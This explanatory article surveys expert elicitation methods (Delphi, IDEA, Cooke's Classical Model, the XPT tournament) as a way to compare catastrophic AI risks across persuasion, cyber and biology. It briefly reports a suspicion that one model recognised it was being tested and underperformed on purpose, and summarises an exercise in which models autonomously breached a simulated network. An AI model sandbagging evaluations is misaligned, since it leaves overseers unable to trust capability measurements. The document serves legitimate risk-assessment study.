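# Expert probability judgments as a common scale for catastrophic AI capabilities in persuasion, cyber and biology

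## Why panels are asked for probabilities when test scores cannot be compared

Structured expert judgment, or expert elicitation, is a way to estimate quantities when there is too little data to calculate them. Organisers put the same questions to several experts under a fixed written procedure, collect a probability from each, and combine the answers by a rule stated in advance. Engineers have used it for reactor accidents and volcanologists for eruptions. In the 2020s researchers began using it for artificial intelligence, largely to estimate how likely AI is to help someone cause a catastrophe.

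Developers and government institutes test AI capabilities in biological weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the mass manipulation of opinion, but nobody can convert the results from one area into the units of another. A probability of harm seems to offer a common scale, because a 1% chance of a disaster ought to mean the same thing whatever the disaster is.

### Three percentages

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. The safety document for the release, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports that the model got 55.78% of 322 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio right. Each question describes a virology laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Human virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from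 their own sub-fields, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

The same model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test reported in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In this test, the model starts from a known software flaw and must write a working exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants.

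In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to AI moved 13.9 percentage points towards the position it argued for, and those who talked to elite competitive debaters moved 8.3 points.

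All three figures are percentages, but they have little else in common, and even their baselines differ. Random guessing would score at most about 6% on the virology test, since there are sixteen ways to mark four statements true or false, and it would score zero on ExploitGym. In the persuasion experiment, zero is the effect of a chat about an unrelated subject.

Test scores can also be hard to compare within a single field. On ExploitBench, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The same model scored 39.0% on a new version built from flaws of the previous three months. In persuasion, the 2026 paper *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites earlier theoretical work to argue that two persuasiveness scores are not comparable when the systems behind them differ in how interactive they are. A lower score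 also may not mean less ability. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of OpenAI's biology tests, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back.

### The distance from a score to a disaster

Test scores in persuasion, cyber and biology differ greatly in how far they are from measuring actual harm, and the size of each gap is partly guesswork. If the gaps were about equal, a rough conversion between the scores might still be possible.

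OpenAI uses the virology test as a proxy for laboratory skill, especially the unwritten kind, which it hypothesises is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. SecureBio also left overtly hazardous material out of the questions. By April 2026, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had already outscored every virologist who took the test, with 52.0%. Nobody can tell from the later model's further four points how much more dangerous the world became.

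Cyber tests can come closer to real attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an exercise by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, in which models attacked a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The models completed the whole intrusion without human help, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists large gaps between the exercise and a real attack. No security team was watching the network, which was small and had no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI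 had switched off the models' safeguards. The goal was also only a single administrator's password hash, which does no harm unless someone uses it.

Persuasion scores are an even less direct measure of harm. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after a median of ten months and found that, among those they reached, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The original conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and participants were paid, whereas a political campaign cannot count on that kind of attention. The same team also found that AI was better than professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children, so a high persuasion score does not measure harm unless someone specifies who is persuading whom of what.

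A short formula makes the difficulty plainer. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm done by a success. Capability tests mostly bear on P, and often on only one stage of it. Suppose a plot has five stages that must all succeed, and AI raises the chance of getting through one of them from 20% to 60%. If the other four stages are each a coin toss, the chance of the whole plot succeeding goes from 1.25% to 3.75%. If the other four each succeed one time in ten, it goes from 0.002% to 0.006%. The test result would be identical in both cases. A test of the model alone gives no value for N or h, which depend on how many people want to attack and on what they hit.

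Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as the common unit for cyber and biological misuse. They chose the values in their cyber calculation themselves, for illustration, and recommend replacing some of them with estimates from a structured panel. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

### Asking for the probability of harm

Panel members can skip some of this arithmetic, or at least do it in their heads. The organisers describe a harmful event precisely enough that everyone would later agree whether it had happened, and ask the panel how likely it is. For example, they might ask for the probability that a single cyberattack causes more than $1 billion of damage during 2028.

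The organisers then ask the panel for the probability of the harm under two assumptions. The panel might answer 4% if no AI system gains a stated ability by the end of 2027. This is the baseline risk, the probability of the harm without the AI advance under study. The panel might answer 6% if a system does gain the ability by then. This second answer is a conditional forecast, a probability given on the assumption that something else has happened. The ability can be anything with a clear pass mark, and researchers have used the virology test above for this purpose.

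The two-point difference between the answers combines the effect of the AI ability with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. If an AI system has passed a hard hacking test by 2027, other AI systems are probably better too, companies may have spent more on defence, and criminals may have noticed what AI can do. A careful forecaster takes all of this into account. Organisers can ask the panel to hold the rest of the world fixed, but then they are asking about a world that is unlikely to exist.

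The $1 billion in the example is a harm threshold, the minimum damage that counts as the event. Legislators have begun to write such thresholds into law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, define catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators thereby set a crude exchange rate between casualties from biology and financial damage from cyber, whether or not they intended to. A change in what people believe doesn't count towards either threshold unless it leads to deaths, injuries or financial losses.

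Uplift is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the tools they already had. An experimenter can measure it directly by giving AI to one group and not to another. People often confuse it with the rise in risk, which can be small even when uplift is large if hardly anyone attempts the crime. Uplift also depends on what AI is compared with, and will look larger against a textbook than against a search engine. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous cyber capability specifies a comparison with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's two cyber thresholds specify no comparison.

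These panels usually include domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts, such as virologists or security researchers, know which stages of an attack are hard but may never have had a forecast scored. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, but they may know little about virology. Neither group has a record of predicting AI-assisted catastrophes, because none have occurred.

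### Earlier uses, and the new demand

Half a century ago, the nuclear industry also needed the probability of an accident that had hardly ever happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces quantified risk assessment to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities using a diagram of how one event leads to another. Where they lacked failure records, they used judgment, which later reactor studies collected much more formally. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where a volcano began erupting in 1995, scientists pooled their probabilities for the next dangerous event to help officials decide which areas to close. Climate researchers have asked specialists similar questions about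 how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will contribute to sea level in 2100, since nobody can wait to observe it.

Jackson and colleagues point out a weakness in the analogy with AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but no one has a comparable list for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings.

Although test scores cannot be compared, the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model "systemic" risks with state-of-the-art methods. It does not define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable.

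The companies define their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's applies when a model's help with cyberattacks leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which no test score can determine. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

Even a capability threshold depends on someone's opinion of where danger begins. OpenAI set its warning line on the virology test at 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores. It had no such benchmark for three newer biology tests, so it held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts before choosing a line. The experts therefore helped set a cutoff score rather than giving a probability that anyone could later check.

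### Consistency, calibration and cross-comparability

Whether probabilities really can serve as the shared unit depends on three properties, and a panel can have one without the others.

Judgments are consistent when they agree with one another between groups, between different wordings of a question, and between a total and its parts. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack next year at 5%, and a week later puts the chance of such an attack on a bank or a power company at 8%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. At least one of the answers is therefore wrong, and this can be known without waiting to see whether an attack happens.

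When a panel is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events it rates at 10% happens. Suppose the members of a panel all give a probability of 20% to each of 50 separate events. They agree with one another, they give the same answers when the organisers reword the questions, and their totals match their parts. If only two of the events then happen, when 20% implied about ten, the panel is badly calibrated even though its answers are perfectly consistent. Comparing those answers with each other could not have revealed the problem.

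Checking a panel's calibration on rare disasters takes a very long time. If a panel puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1% a year when the true figure is 0.2%, it overstates the danger fivefold. Yet the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is 82% at the panel's figure and 96% at the true one, so two decades without one would barely help to tell the two figures apart. Researchers therefore score forecasters on more ordinary questions that resolve sooner, and hope that the skill carries over.

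Probabilities are cross-comparable if the same figure means the same thing for different kinds of harm. Suppose virologists give a deliberately caused epidemic a 2% chance, and security specialists give a ruinous cyberattack a 2% chance. To check whether the two figures are comparable, an organiser asks both groups how likely an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more is somewhere in the world next month. The historical record suggests about 8%, but the virologists say 2% and the security specialists say 20%. If the virologists also underestimate risks in their own field, and the security specialists also overestimate them in theirs, the epidemic is more likely than the cyberattack, even though both were given a 2% chance.

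Two panels that were each well calibrated in their own field would pass this test automatically, but it is still worth running because nobody can yet establish their calibration on catastrophes. The questions must also cover the same time period and similar levels of harm. A 2% risk each year is much larger than a 2% risk by 2035, and an epidemic that kills 50 people is not equivalent to one that kills a million. Before any of this, organisers of a persuasion panel must decide what event would count as the disaster.

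## How opinions are turned into probabilities, and how experts are scored

Once organisers have defined the event, they need a way to get a probability from each expert and a rule for combining the answers. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, list what tends to go wrong when experts meet and talk until they agree. Forceful people dominate, some experts hide their real views, and a person who alone knows a relevant fact often fails to get it across. Groups can also become overconfident or more extreme in their views.

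### Delphi studies

In a Delphi study, the experts do not have to meet. The organisers send everyone the same written questions, and each expert answers privately and gives reasons. A facilitator then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing or the organisers reach a limit they set beforehand. The organisers then report a summary, often the median.

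Suppose five experts put the chance of an attack at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 30%. If the fifth explains that a safeguard the others were counting on lapsed last year, the others will probably raise their estimates. If the fifth's only reason is a general sense of dread, the fifth may lower theirs. The responses are anonymous, so an expert's fame or forcefulness carries no extra weight.

Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is weak evidence of accuracy. Experts may move towards the middle because they learned something or because they dislike disagreeing with the group, and the final answers look the same either way. Readers can better judge why experts moved if the organisers publish the first-round answers and the reasons for each change.

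### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It keeps the private estimates of a Delphi study but lets the experts talk. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives an initial estimate. A facilitator then shows the group the spread of answers, and they discuss why they differ, without having to agree. They often find that two people had read the question differently. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers aggregate these, usually with a plain average.

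For each quantity, the experts answer four questions in order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Organisers ask for the extremes first so that experts don't start from a best guess and set too narrow a range around it. The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, lets organisers convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert expects ransomware to hit 60 hospitals next year, with a range of 40 to 100 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 30 to 120. This method is crude because it assumes that the width of a range is proportional to the confidence level.

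The fourth question works for a quantity that someone can eventually count, such as a number of hospitals, but it works badly for the chance of a single catastrophe. The catastrophe will either happen or not, so nobody will ever observe a "true" 2% to compare with an expert's range. Organisers who want the probability of an event therefore often stop after the third question. Researchers have used versions of both Delphi and IDEA for AI risks.

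### How the pooling rule changes the answer

After either procedure, the organisers still have several probabilities to combine, and the rule they use can affect the result more than the experts' discussion did. Suppose three experts give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.01%, 0.3% and 10%. The mean is 3.4%, about eleven times the median of 0.3%. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three figures multiplied together, is also roughly 0.3%.

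The rules also differ in whose opinion counts. In this table one expert at a time changes their mind.

| Pooling rule | Original answers | Highest expert moves from 10% to 20% | Lowest expert moves from 0.01% to 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.31% | 0.39% | 0.07% |

The highest estimate almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. The geometric mean is very sensitive to the lowest estimate, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

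The right way to combine experts' probabilities depends on why they disagree. If they hold incompatible theories and any one of them might be correct, the mean makes sense, because a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 10% already implies an overall probability above 3%. If they share a theory but are making noisy guesses at factors that they then multiply, the geometric mean looks better, because errors in such guesses are more symmetrical when measured as ratios. Disagreement about AI catastrophes seems closer to the first case, which favours the mean, although one panellist with a very high estimate can then determine the result. At the very least, nobody should compare one panel's median with another panel's mean.

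Similar trouble arises when experts give ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but which both consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead spreads the probability over both experts' ranges.

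In a real example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging the medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the averaged distribution, a method that doesn't require knowing which experts are accurate.

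### Cooke's Classical Model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s for testing which experts are good. Before the experts answer the target questions, they answer seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Dong and colleagues suggest that a seed question in a study of the steel industry might be what fraction of US pig iron Indiana consumed in a given period.

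For each of N seeds, the expert states three values, called quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The three values cut the number line into four bins, and if the expert is well calibrated, true answers should fall into them in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The organisers count where the true answers actually fell and write the observed proportions as s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). They measure the mismatch with a quantity called relative information:

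I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin contributes zero. The organisers then calculate 2N·I(s, p) and look it up in a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard reference for how large such mismatches get by chance. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's stated probabilities were correct.

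With ten seeds, four possible results look like this:

| True answers in each bin | 2N·I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

In the third row, four of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should have contained nine of them. This looks like a poor result, but it could be bad luck. In the last row, six fell outside, which bad luck is unlikely to explain.

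Differences between scores mean much less in the upper half of the scale than in the lower half. Cooke and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.83 is therefore no real evidence of greater skill than a score of 0.55, although it gives the expert 50% more weight in the next step.

#### Information and weights

An expert could stay calibrated by giving enormous ranges that help nobody, so Cooke added an information score. For each seed, the organisers take a background range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, plus 10% at either end. They compare the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that range:

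information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that the expert's four bins cover. The organisers average the result over all the seeds.

Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100 on every question. Expert A's quantiles are 40, 50 and 60, which gives an information score of 1.15. Expert B's are 20, 50 and 80, for a score of 0.23. An expert's weight is proportional to

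calibration score × information score

with a weight of zero for anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. If A has a calibration score of 0.10 and B has 0.55, both products come to about 0.12 and the two count almost equally. If six of A's ten ranges missed, A's share would fall below 2%.

Calibration largely determines the weights because it varies much more between experts than information does. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. The organisers choose the cutoff by scoring the weighted combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, then keeping the cutoff that gives the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In one study of political violence,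 one member of a panel of 15 received 98% of the weight.

### Does the weighting work?

Colson and Cooke compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 studies completed between 2006 and March 2015. Cooke's weights gave the higher product of calibration and information in 32 of them. But the comparison favoured Cooke's weights, because it relied on the same seed questions used to set them, and the organisers had chosen the cutoff to maximise this product.

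A proper test would use the answers to the target questions, but these rarely become available. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the seeds and scored both combinations on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten seeds. Cooke's weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and his weights scored better in 42.

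Cooke's weights did better overall than equal weights in the 49 studies because they gave narrower distributions, which more than made up for slightly worse calibration. On the withheld questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Neither score is poor, since a perfect expert averages 0.5. But the difference matters for catastrophe forecasts, because a government that wants to know whether a 1% risk is really 1% cares mainly about calibration.

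Earlier tests had been less favourable. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing the method on fresh questions, removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies. Cooke's weights won in nine of them, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng ran the same test on 28 studies and found that Cooke's weights did significantly better, but when they then ran it on 40, they found no significant difference.

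Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed question at a time biases the test against weighting experts by performance. In their example, one expert always gives heads an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the two get equal weight. If the tester withholds one of the tails, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight based on the remaining tosses, and the combined forecast gives the withheld tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. Whichever toss the tester withholds, the expert who gave that result the lower probability gains weight. The reply is convincing, and the same bias presumably affects Colson and Cooke's own splits, where it would work against the method they favour.

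Cooke co-wrote both of the large favourable studies, although the data are public. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), which comes from outside that group, compared equal weights, Cooke's weights and SHELF on the same questions for a clinical trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. In a facilitated SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) meeting, experts first give private judgments, then discuss them and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing it all. All three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This was only one panel, but it suggests that discussion can provide at least some of the benefit that Cooke's method gets from scoring experts.

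### Few seeds, and seeds that move together

A scoring rule is proper if experts get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Critics have pointed out that Cooke's calibration score isn't proper, and the table above shows how someone might exploit it. A person who knew nothing about the subject could aim for the top row by giving eight extremely wide ranges, four with medians far too high and four with medians far too low, plus one range entirely above any possible answer and one entirely below. The calibration score would be 0.83, but the eight wide ranges would greatly reduce the information score.

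Colson and Cooke answer that the product of the two scores, used with a cutoff, is proper in the long run. They also object to the usual alternative of scoring each question separately and adding up the results. An expert who gives heads 50% on every toss gets the same total whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100, so you can't tell from the total that the expert was wrong in the second case. The objection is fair, but a proof about the long run is limited reassurance when a typical study has about ten seed questions.

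Clemen thought the method probably needs more than ten seed questions. Williams and colleagues cite a much higher estimate by Bolger and Rowe, who concluded that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments. Small seed sets can be used to detect gross overconfidence, but not to rank two decent experts.

Gross overconfidence is common. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05, while only about one in twenty well-calibrated experts should score that low. To check whether the differences between experts were noise, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have landed in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Some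 experts are therefore better calibrated than others, at least across the questions in one sitting.

All these tests assume that the seeds are independent, but often they are not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) examines what happens when seeds share a cause. For eight of the 21 seeds in the political violence study, experts estimated the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region of the world. A worldwide surge that year would have pushed many of the answers into the experts' top bins together. An expert who had made one mistake, or been unlucky once, would then seem to have made eight mistakes.

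Calleo's simplest correction replaces N in the formula with an effective number of seeds:

N(effective) = N / design effect

The design effect is 1 for independent seeds and rises as they become more alike. With a design effect of 2, the expert in the third row of the table above has five effective seeds, and their score rises from 0.10 to about 0.37. Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 seeds in each of three real studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how far the shared influence reaches.

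Without a correction, adding related seed questions makes the scoring less reliable. In Calleo's most extreme simulation, with 100 strongly related seed questions, the standard score fell below 0.05 for 68% of perfectly calibrated experts. A design effect of 2 would shift more than 5% of the total weight among experts in 44% of 45 published studies.

However, the correction does not improve the combined forecast. In simulation, forecasts made with the corrected weights were about as accurate on new questions as those made with the original weights, or slightly less accurate. This is because the standard score rated every expert too low but still rated the worst-calibrated experts lowest. The correction is mainly useful to people who use the calibration score itself as evidence, such as anyone comparing two panels.

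### Seed questions for an AI catastrophe

Good seed questions resemble the target questions. In one of the first studies of Cooke's method, experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their scores on questions from their own field. Williams and colleagues relay advice that seed questions should preferably come from the same field as the target questions and concern the future rather than the past.

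For AI misuse, perhaps the best available seed question is one about the result of an uplift trial that is not yet known. Organisers could ask biologists what share of novices with access to AI will complete a laboratory task, and score their answers within months. Jackson and colleagues report a related proposal, from a workshop on AI risk modelling, to compare trial results with a risk model's estimates before using those results as inputs to the model. Such a seed question covers only how much AI helps a person who tries, not the number of attempts or how much harm a successful one would do.

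Cybersecurity offers more material for seed questions because researchers can count newly exploited software flaws every month and insurers can total their losses. In biology, organisers might ask about reported laboratory infections or the size of the next outbreak of a known disease. For persuasion, they could ask how far the next experiment will shift opinions, though this is only distantly related to a catastrophe. The seed questions would therefore differ in difficulty and relevance across domains. Calleo warns that even equally relevant sets give scores on different scales if the questions in one set are more interdependent than those in the other. A cyber panel with a calibration score of 0.4 and a biology panel with a score of 0.2 may therefore be equally good.

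Seed questions about AI progress would be easy to write and quick to resolve, but their answers can be correlated, which is a serious flaw. If an organiser asks for ten test scores at the end of next year, one unexpectedly strong model could push all ten answers into the top bin. Calleo shows that, in his model, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be worth more than about 15 independent ones.

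Cooke's method is also awkward to apply to catastrophes, because it scores ranges for quantities and a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Organisers could ask instead for the number of deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks by 2030, but an expert who thinks there is a 97% chance of no such deaths would give zero for all three quantiles. The expert would give the same answers whether they feared a thousand deaths or a hundred million.

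It is also unclear whether skill on seed questions carries over to rare events. The withheld-question tests show that it carries over from some seed questions to others in the same study. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the results might not extend to the target questions if experts' scores depended on circumstances peculiar to the seed questions, and they offer the shuffling test as evidence that the scores did not. But that test also uses only seed questions, which concern ordinary quantities. Jackson and colleagues similarly leave open whether superforecasters' skill extends to technical judgments about AI, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

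Organisers could get a direct test sooner by asking about many rare events at once, but they would need a lot of them. If an expert gives each event a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%, organisers would need about 70 independent events for a 50% chance that at least one occurs.

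## Forecasting tournaments and their record on resolved questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast both rare catastrophes and ordinary events in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some of the questions about ordinary events have since resolved, so readers can now consider the participants' views on catastrophe alongside their record on those questions.

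The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risk in general. The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

### How the tournament worked

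*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate. Finally, everyone submitted forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

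The organisers offered rewards for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030, for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, and for predicting what other participants would say. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that most of the money was not for forecasts of extinction, so participants had little financial reason to distort them.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a method called reciprocal scoring for questions that will not resolve for decades. Teams of good forecasters are rewarded for predicting each other's median answers, and the organisers can check these predictions within days. A team that expects the others to think hard and answer honestly should do the same, because its best guess at the truth is also its best guess at what they will say. The argument fails if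 the teams collude. It also fails if they share a bias, since a forecaster who notices the bias scores higher by copying it than by correcting it.

Superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts. But Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, found that superforecasters were better only at predicting one another, and that both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other. People with high scores also tended to give lower risk estimates. The five top-scoring AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all 30.

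### Probabilities of catastrophe and extinction

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The table shows each group's median probability for the period up to the end of 2100. The AI figures are from Hadshar, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures from Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

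| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters rated engineered pathogens the least likely of the three causes on both measures, and Williams reports that biological risk came last in every group of participants. The one exception in the table is that biorisk experts gave extinction from their own field a higher probability than nuclear experts gave extinction from theirs. Only seven biorisk experts supplied that estimate.

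The organisers also collected the pathogen figures differently. The institute's funders worried that written debate about such pathogens might produce dangerous information, so the organisers kept these questions out of the main tournament. They put them in separate surveys before and after the tournament and did not ask for reasons, whereas forecasters gave their AI and nuclear figures after months of debate. Nobody knows how much this difference contributed to biology's low ranking, but the pathogen figures were not very stable. Superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold between the two surveys.

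The three causes also overlap. Participants who feared an AI catastrophe mentioned biological and nuclear weapons among the ways it might happen, so a pandemic that an AI system designed and released could count towards two rows of the table. Cyberattacks and mass persuasion have no row, so participants who feared either could express that only through the AI questions.

Superforecasters and experts were closest on risks with some historical precedent. They put the probability of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen at 1% and 0.85% respectively, but differed a hundredfold on extinction from an engineered one. On nuclear weapons, they differed by a factor of two on catastrophe and about seven on extinction. Much of the nuclear disagreement was about the climate after a war. Some forecasters thought that even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear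 winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one.

The answers can also be checked for consistency. Superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only 0.47%, which leaves more than half of the total without a stated source. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and part of the gap may represent causes that nobody named.

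The biorisk experts' answers are harder to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast was that no biological attack by a state or anyone else would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. Yet they gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) within a five-year period by 2100. Laboratory accidents or attacks after 2050 could explain the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may have considered other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes.

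### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how participants did on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 by the institute's count. That count apparently treats different dates and parts of a question separately. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI progress.

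Both groups greatly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
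| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though an average of 24.6% is still low for events that happened. The four results share a cause, as related seed questions do, so they are closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On the AI questions, the AI experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were more accurate.

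Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

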